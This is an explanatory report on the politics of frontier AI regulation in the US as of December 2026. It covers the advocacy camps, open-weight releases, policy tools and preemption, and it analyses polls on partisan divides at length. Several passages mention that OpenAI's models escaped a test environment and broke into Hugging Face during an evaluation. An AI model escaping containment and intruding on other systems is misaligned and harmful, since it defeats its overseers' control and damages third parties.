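# The Politics of AI Regulation: Party Division, Advocacy Strategy and the Fights Between Open-Source Developers, Industry and Safety Groups

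## Who is fighting over AI regulation, and about what?

The politics of AI regulation is the contest over what rules, if any, governments should impose on companies that build advanced AI. As of December 2026, the US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most powerful models. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Donald Trump, whose administration has opposed binding safety rules, remains president until January 2029.

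National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* distinguishes two kinds of AI regulation. One governs the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing; Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in 2024. The other governs the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The current fight is mainly about this second kind. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Only a handful of models have passed that threshold so far.

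The argument became much more intense in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 8 September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports. Trump responded by calling talk of AI destroying the world a "hoax".

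### The camps

Safety advocates campaign for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. They fear that people will use models to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that AI systems will escape human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, is the best-known advocate. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes safety advocates from effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk, though the distinction is blurry in practice. According to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026), safety advocates want binding rules on frontier companies now and want both parties to take up the issue.

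The frontier companies disagree with one another, and some have taken inconsistent positions. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, and Anthropic funds a network of political groups that favour safety rules. In June 2026 OpenAI went further and asked for compulsory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this position to a mixture of real concern and business interest. Yet OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) that campaigns against candidates who want regulation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were among those who pressed Trump in May 2026 to shelve an order on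 voluntary testing. By September, though, Musk was saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was right.

Brockman's partners in Leading the Future are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in technology start-ups. Venture investors like them believe that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects large incumbents and helps China, and that a single federal law should replace the rules of fifty states. The point about incumbents has some merit, because a compliance department costs about the same whether or not a company has customers. National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) notes that start-ups fear such costs will bankrupt them before they make a profit. Illinois partly addresses this concern by imposing the heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

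Open-weight developers publish their models for anyone to download. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI companies use, has become their most vocal ally in Washington. Their case depends on a technical matter explained below.

Groups concerned with children, work and civil rights mostly focus on harms that AI already causes. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others in the AI ethics camp point to biased hiring tools, facial recognition, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Teachers' unions have joined tech workers in what Gage calls the AI populist camp, which objects to who controls the technology. Many conservatives get involved because of child safety. All these people say they want "safety", but they mean different things by it. An earlier edition of Gage's *The AI Factions* lists extinction risk as one camp's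 meaning and bias and discrimination as another's.

Both parties are divided over AI regulation. Trump and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, want companies to police themselves, but The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* counts Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah, Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox, among the Republican sceptics of the industry. Democratic leaders want Congress to act. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* finds their members split over licensing, liability and taxation, and some on the party's left want an immediate pause.

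### What an open-weight release is

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A company with a closed model keeps the file on its own servers. Users send requests over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair faults or switch the model off.

When an open-weight developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing hardware can run the model privately and train it further into a derivative model, which may lack the original's safeguards. (Strictly, "open-source" also requires open code, information about the training data and a suitable licence.) The developer can later take down the download page, but it cannot remove copies from machines it does not control and mostly does not know about, and the owners of those machines can copy the weights again.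 If someone finds six months after release that a model gives real help in making a pathogen, the developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep the old one. Any check meant to prevent such harm therefore has to come before publication.

Users also value the permanence of open weights. A small firm that holds the weights can keep its data private and keep running its model even if the developer later changes its prices or terms. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, among them Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Andreessen's firm, signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the letter argued that limits would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models. Nvidia could also point to Hugging Face, which had used GLM 5.2, an open-weight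 model from China, to help contain the intrusion by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei said the company opposes a categorical ban on open weights but wants safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants to limit China's access to chips and to respond to distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. China complicates any American rule on open weights because Congress can restrict what American companies publish, and perhaps what American customers use, but cannot stop Chinese companies from releasing models. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the world's largest open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 16 July.

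### The policy tools, from mildest to strongest

**Transparency reports.** All three state laws require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. California therefore lets companies design their own precautions, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. The approach also has support on the centre-right, where AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than detailed rules can. Investors and start-ups worry about the cost and about having to meet different reporting requirements in fifty states. People who fear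 catastrophe object that the developer writes the plan, so a company can follow its plan fully and still take weak precautions.

**Incident reporting.** California requires developers to report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies have reason to worry about these reports because congressional investigators can ask for them. Safety advocates have reason to worry about which incidents the laws cover. According to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*, California's law did not apply to the Hugging Face intrusion because it happened during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour.

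In an **outside audit**, an independent body checks whether the company does what it says. Illinois was the first state to require such audits every year, starting in 2028. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, objected that the state would be asking private auditors for "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The objection is fair, because the profession is young and has few agreed standards. Audits still have wide support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley who says large developers and safety advocates agree on disclosure and auditing. In September, six companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord with Trump that creates no legal duty. The agreed date for hiring the auditors is 31 December 2026 (CNA,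 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

Under **liability** rules, courts make the developer pay for harm that its model causes. The prospect of a large judgment is supposed to make companies careful without any official having to approve anything in advance. Almost every developer dislikes this, and open-weight developers have an extra reason to, because they could face claims over uses they can't see or stop. The White House sided with developers in March 2026, when it proposed that states should not penalise them for a third party's unlawful conduct. But Hawley and several Democrats have bills that would impose new liability on developers.

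**Licensing** requires a company to get government approval before it releases a model. Start-ups and open-weight developers fear it more than large companies do, since a big firm can afford the process and may even gain from it. Critics call that regulatory capture, meaning that rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. The Decoder adds that compulsory review could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out a licence. In practice the policy has been less clear, since the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them only after talks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford think that a Democratic licensing bill would in effect write the administration's current approach into law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

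**A pause or ban** would have the government stop some kinds of AI development, temporarily or permanently. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define loosely as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Johnson replies that hasty rules would lose the race to China. Several heads of frontier companies now favour some slowing, and more than 1,100 people at those companies signed a petition for an international effort to build the tools for it. Politicians on both sides tend to conflate a ban with slowing frontier development at a chosen pace, which is much milder.

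A bipartisan "kill switch" bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to suspend them or shut them down. A company could probably do this for a model on its own servers, but it is hard to see how it could do so once other people have the weights on their own computers.

### States, Congress and the president

American states may regulate AI companies unless federal law preempts their rules, which happens when Congress passes a valid law that conflicts with a state's or expressly displaces it. A federal rule can serve as a floor, which lets states demand more, or as a ceiling, which forbids them from doing so. A moratorium is a blunter measure in which Congress would bar states from making or enforcing AI laws for a number of years, with or without a federal rule in their place.

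The White House has asked Congress for a single, light national standard that overrides state rules on AI development, while Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. A president cannot settle the question alone. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and consider withholding money from states that have them. DeSantis answered that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

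A few states can set terms for the whole country because the three frontier laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market and about 20% of the population. The laws also leave room for Congress to set standards. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a developer may meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

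The obstacle in Congress is the number of votes a bill needs. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block a final vote by refusing to end debate (the filibuster). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic House members in the new Congress. A bill that every Democrat supports would therefore still need the votes of four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

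Budget bills can pass the Senate without the usual 60 votes, and Republican leaders tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that way in 2025. Sponsors can also attach a measure to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. In early December 2026, three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. None would override stronger state laws, and only one had a Republican backer.

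### Four things called polarisation

People who say AI has become "polarised" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Most Democratic voters may want one rule and most Republican voters another, but polls mostly find agreement on whether to regulate AI at all. Voters may also differ in how much they care about the issue (its salience), which can change how they vote even when their opinions match.

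Voters may distrust the other party even when they have no disagreement with it about AI. Political scientists call this distrust affective polarisation. A Republican who likes the idea of outside audits may turn against an audit bill after learning that Democrats wrote it.

Party leaders may take opposed positions whatever their voters think, and they had done so by September 2026, when the Democratic leaders in Congress called for urgent action and Johnson warned against it. Voters who know little about an issue often treat such statements as signals of what people like them are supposed to believe (elite cues), so a split among leaders can later divide voters.

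The conflict can be fierce even when it cuts across party lines. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* describes a dispute that set technology executives against Trump and united populists of left and right. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that the 2025 moratorium failed in the Senate after Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon opposed it. Sanders and Bannon appeared together again in September 2026, at a Washington conference on reining in AI. They agreed that Congress should act, but Sanders asked for a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

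## Are voters divided by party over AI?

Most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to regulate AI. They disagree much more about whom they trust to do it, and Democrats give the issue more weight when they vote. Politicians can cite accurate polls to call AI either a bipartisan issue or a polarised one, because pollsters have asked about different things.

### Concern

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell nine points after 2023.

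In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the pace of AI instead, and about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. Two other polls make it doubtful that concern had split along party lines in 15 months. YouGov (2026) had asked almost the same question at the end of May, and 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answered "too quickly". CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September and concluded that views of AI do not closely follow partisanship (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

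Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, as party leaders took opposing positions. But the answer options may also explain part of the gap. In YouGov's published results, about 12% of people picked none of the three speeds. In the AP-NORC results reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, the three speeds add up to 99%. If undecided Republicans chose "about right" when they had to pick a speed, the gap would widen without anyone becoming less worried.

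Wording affects answers even more when polls ask about the worst fears. In July 2023, three in four members of each party said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race (Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023)). In April 2025, when political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked whether AI will threaten the future of humanity, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said it would. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, only 22% of Americans agreed and half disagreed.

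### Specific rules

The most quoted figures on specific rules come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a non-profit that campaigns for more cautious AI development. In January 2025 it asked 1,228 people about requiring companies to adopt safety measures and get a government board's approval before releasing an advanced model, a rule close to licensing. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 74% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans were in favour. In June 2026 AIPI asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between light-touch oversight and a formal review of the most advanced models before release, which it compared to the review of new drugs. The review was chosen by 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans.

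The full June questionnaire, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), suggests that question wording explains much of the apparent drop in Republican support for regulation over those 17 months. It includes several questions on nearly the same policy, and the party gap is different each time. In both parties, 72% supported a bill in Congress to require safety tests before release. When the question described a formal review that White House officials were considering, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When it described testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, support was 56% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans. Democrats seem to like a safety review less when the wording reminds them that the current administration would run it.

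AIPI gives a margin of error of 4.2 points for the whole sample, which implies about seven points for each party and about ten for the difference between them. The 12-point gap on the drug-style review is therefore only slightly larger than the margin of error, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

The Amherst researchers, who were not campaigning on the issue, found the same gap between the parties but lower support overall, with 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanting the government to regulate AI strictly. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) add that party had no significant effect once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because ideology and party overlap heavily in the United States, and controlling for ideology therefore removes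 much of the difference between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican.

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) shows a larger gap in a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted in February and March 2026. Overall, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. The Republican majority is notable given the party leaders' position on regulation. But answering "too little" also meant criticizing a government that Trump was running, so a Republican who would welcome outside audits but approves of the president could easily say the government was doing about the right amount.

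### Trust

The parties differ most clearly on trust, and the less trusting party has changed. In August 2024, under Joe Biden, Pew found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%. The second survey, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), covered 5,119 adults and had a margin of error of just over two points for each party, so the reversal is well beyond chance. The national total barely shows it, rising only from 62% to 67%.

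The obvious explanation is that people trust a government run by their own side. Democrats also had a more specific reason to lose confidence, since Trump had reversed earlier federal oversight of AI. That could explain their 20-point change without party loyalty, but not why Republicans became more confident in regulation by an administration that wanted less of it. Another Pew survey, of 3,605 adults in March 2025, found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU.

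The parties have also diverged in their views of companies. In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly, whereas the parties had barely differed on this in 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris poll, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Nvidia, Meta and X also had better reputations among Republicans.

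Anthropic, new to the ranking, had a gap of only one point. Earlier in the year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That could have made Democrats like the company more and Republicans like it less, so the small gap is a little surprising. Perhaps most people had not heard of the dispute, or did not care.

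Annenberg also asked survey respondents whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than him in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have. Annenberg points out that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight (immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76) and that 22% of each party expected no difference between the two. The gap is still very large, but a question that names Harris and Trump measures party loyalty more than views about AI. That loyalty was slightly weaker on AI regulation than in the other seven areas.

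Loyalty is also weaker when pollsters ask about the parties without naming a candidate. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten of each thought neither was. Many voters firmly believe that someone should control AI but are unsure who should do it.

### Salience

In November 2026, NBC's exit poll asked people how much AI data centres had mattered to their vote for Congress. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% called the issue crucial and another 33% a major factor. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to give one of these two answers, by 65% to 39%, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. MeriTalk describes the question as covering AI as well as data centres.

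In other polls, very few voters ranked AI first. In NBC's own October poll, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among people's reasons for their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These results are consistent with the exit poll, which let people call an issue "major" without ranking it against others, while the other two asked for a single top priority. Someone who cares most about prices but also dislikes a nearby data centre could call AI a major issue and still name prices first.

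It is harder to tell whether the issue changed votes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that it did, partly because voters blame data centres for high electricity prices. It concedes that Democrats who put data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, and suggests that by then candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, described in The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This is a correlation from a single survey, and people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)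 found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Opposition to data centres is also weak evidence that voters want rules for frontier models such as incident reporting or outside audits. On election day the side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures related to data centres, with little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. But when the August survey asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

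### Comparing the gaps

| Question | Date | Source | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | May–June 2026 | YouGov | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | Los Angeles Times | about 75 | about 50 | about 25 |
| Require safety measures and approval before release | January 2025 | Transformer | 74 | 74 | 0 |
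| Formal review of the most advanced models | June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better | February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73 | 8 | 65 |
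| AI data centres a crucial or major factor in vote | November 2026 | MeriTalk | 65 | 39 | 26 |

The gaps in these rows are zero and one in 2025 and mostly much larger in 2026, but this does not establish that AI polarised the public, because almost every row reports a different question and the pollsters interviewed different kinds of people. Pew and Annenberg surveyed adults and counted independents who lean towards a party as members of it. AIPI surveyed likely voters and kept independents separate. NBC interviewed people who had voted.

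Only repeated questions can show a trend, and few poll questions about AI have been repeated. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' and Democrats' levels of concern about AI converged up to June 2025. On confidence in the government, the party that was more confident in 2024 was the less confident one in 2026.

The best available comparison of views on actual rules comes from two AIPI polls, in January 2025 and June 2026, that asked people to choose between no regulation and a ban on building more powerful AI systems. In the first poll, 47% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the ban; it was conducted from January 19 to 21, around Trump's inauguration. By June 2026 the figures were 73% and 56%. Support had risen in both parties, but much more among Democrats, which opened a 17-point gap. If those numbers are right, it is misleading to describe the change as Republicans turning against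 AI regulation. However, both polls come from one advocacy group, and the second sampled likely voters.

### Objections to the polls

AIPI wants stricter rules, and some of its questions give reason to suspect that it words them to win support for those rules. When it asked people whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of powerful AI and that Congress should address it, 84% agreed, which is unsurprising because the question states the conclusion before asking for an opinion. In June 2024 it asked people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and moving as fast as possible to be first. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of each party chose the careful option.

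Pollsters without AIPI's stake in the issue get similar answers. In December 2025 a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly polled 1,001 registered voters for Fox News, and eight in ten preferred careful development to rapid advancement (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). The Amherst and Annenberg surveys also found Republican majorities for regulation, though smaller ones than AIPI usually reports. So AIPI appears to be right about which side has the majority, but its percentages are probably somewhat high. Press coverage can make support look higher still. A USA Today article carried in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, led with the 68% who wanted a drug-style review and left out the 59% who, in the same poll, supported government testing after reading a critic's argument.

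Wording distorts poll results more when the question is whether states or Washington should make the rules. In December 2025 the firm Fabrizio Ward polled 1,000 registered voters for Building America's Future, a group promoting a single national standard. It found that 53% preferred one federal standard and 33% preferred to let each state set its own (Reyner, 2025). The same month Demand Progress, a group opposed to preemption, released a poll of 2,257 likely voters on Republican efforts to stop states from regulating AI. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025), 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to block those efforts. Each group got results that supported its position, as rival pollsters had in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian safety bill.

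Both answers could still be sincere. Fabrizio Ward asked about a national standard as if one were available, while Demand Progress asked about taking away the rules states could make in the meantime. In June 2026 AIPI offered a middle option, under which states may regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Half of voters chose it, including 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans, so a poll that omits this option makes half the public choose an answer they would not otherwise give. Another 20% thought states should be free to set their own rules whether or not Congress passes a law, and 16% thought states should not regulate AI at all.

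A deeper objection is that most respondents have never heard the case against the rules they support. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to address this in July and August 2025 by giving 1,202 adults arguments on both sides before asking for their views. Support stayed very high. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* says that 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats would require AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring or health care to pass a government test before use. It also says that 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported government audits of programs already in use.

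That is good evidence that agreement persists after voters hear the arguments. But these proposals were mainly about the use of AI in decisions about people, and regulating frontier models raises different objections, such as the race with China and the future of open weights. AIPI's questions that presented both sides come closer to that debate. Support for various measures on those questions ranged from 55% to 71%, compared with 78% who preferred guardrails to no regulation when AIPI gave no arguments. No survey of this kind reproduces a real campaign, in which the arguments come from leaders whom voters already like or dislike.

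### Is the American pattern unusual?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of hypothetical proposals that varied randomly in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The advantage over an ordinary poll is that people have to trade one feature against another and cannot approve of everything.

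Across the seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 percentage points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The 2,012 Americans were fairly typical, though they were among the strongest supporters of regulation overall. They preferred safety to innovation and governments to firms, and had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between left and right in support for government rules, though they had predicted that people on the left would be keener. People who thought AI was more risky and unpredictable had a stronger preference for safety.

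Agreement across the political spectrum on regulating AI is therefore not unique to the United States. The result applies less directly to American parties, because the researchers measured ideology by views on income equality, public ownership and the role of government, and tested its effect across all seven countries combined. Combining the countries could hide a moderate gap between Republicans and Democrats.

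The same data also help explain how Democrats can lose faith in the government and still want it to regulate. Across the seven countries, people who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulation than people who did not. Low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is common in other countries too. Axios reports that in a 17-country survey the accounting firm KPMG published in early 2023, this confidence was 49% in the United States, 47% in Japan and 45% in the United Kingdom.

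## Why did party leaders divide over AI safety?

American politicians began regulating AI with little party conflict. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied that early period in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (*Policy & Internet*, 2026), surveying state legislators and tracing how four bills became law between 2019 and 2022. They argue that the parties could agree on AI as long as nobody tied it to a subject they already fought over.

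### State legislators before the split

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. Of these, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Members of both parties also worried about AI's social and ethical risks. They disagreed much more on questions about the police, the armed forces or the size of government.

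| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 |
| Would support a privacy law | 70 | 61 |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28 | 31 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to looser oversight | 67 | 38 |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51 | 18 |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65 | 29 |

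Only about 2% of the legislators responded, none of them from California or Texas, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties would have to reach roughly 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. The survey is therefore better evidence of disagreement about policing, weapons and regulation than of agreement on any issue.

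The four bills show more clearly how a debate becomes partisan. Jacobson and colleagues identify four partisan triggers, features of a debate that activate existing party loyalties.

How supporters of a bill define the problem can divide the parties. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and opponents disputed this. The sponsor, a Republican, then stopped talking about bias, dropped a requirement that the software be free of it, and asked only that the public be able to see how the software worked. The legislature passed that version unanimously. In Colorado two years later, supporters of a bill on insurance pricing kept the focus on racial discrimination, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

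Party division also depends on the choice of policy tool. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied entirely on AI to decide whom to interview in person would also have to report applicants' race to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it carried no penalties.

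Legislators also respond to who argues for or against a bill. In Colorado's insurance debate, ten insurance associations opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. A year later, six academics backed a strict Colorado bill on facial recognition, only two industry witnesses opposed it, and some Republicans voted for it. Businesses can also lead Republicans to support regulation. Idaho's bail insurers helped draft the state's bill because the software threatened their income.

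The remaining trigger is the policy area a bill falls under, since each area has its own committees, lobbyists and old disputes. Political scientists call such an area a subsystem, and Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a favorable one "subsystem shopping". Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which helped keep it from becoming another fight about crime.

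This account is plausible, but four bills are too few to separate the triggers. Colorado's insurance bill combined a racial framing, a burden on business, hostile industry witnesses and a familiar quarrel over consumer protection, and any of these could have caused the party-line vote. The researchers also looked only at bills that passed, which leaves out any that party conflict blocked. All four bills concerned the use of AI in decisions about people, and frontier models were not yet an issue.

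### From Biden's order to "woke AI"

Later events fit the account fairly well. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. It also told agencies to prevent discrimination by AI, so Republicans who disliked that part had a reason to reject the whole order. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order because, they said, it imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Trump repealed it in his first week back in office. In July 2025 he signed another order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* (2026).

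The charge of political bias has since spread to state regulation. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on chatbots. In it, the FTC warned that companies could break the law by designing chatbots to serve "ideological objectives" or to avoid discriminatory outputs. As an example, it suggested that Colorado's law on AI in hiring and similar decisions might expose a company to federal liability.

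Part of the division comes from the word "safety", which developers use both for training a model to refuse help with a bioweapon and for training it to avoid offensive answers. A conservative who sees avoiding offensive answers as censorship may come to distrust the bioweapon rules as well.

Vice President JD Vance made the new definition of the problem explicit at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said an earlier conference had been about AI safety, but he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". To someone whose main worry is that America might miss an opportunity, almost any rule looks like an obstacle.

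The people advising Republicans had changed too. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, and David Sacks, a wealthy investor in AI, became the president's adviser on the subject. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) recounts that when Trump asked Sacks to help propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, Andreessen's firm quickly sent Congress nine proposals of its own. Republican politicians were already inclined to listen to business. Asked in the 2021 survey whose views mattered most on AI, Republican state legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The best-known company asking for safety rules, Anthropic, was in open dispute with the Pentagon.

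Competition with China also made AI a national security issue, and it has been used to argue against rules for American developers. In September 2026 Trump told technology executives that the race would have "a winner" and "a loser". McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* reports both that remark and his claim that regulation could slow America down. But the rivalry has brought the parties together behind rules for American chip sellers. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

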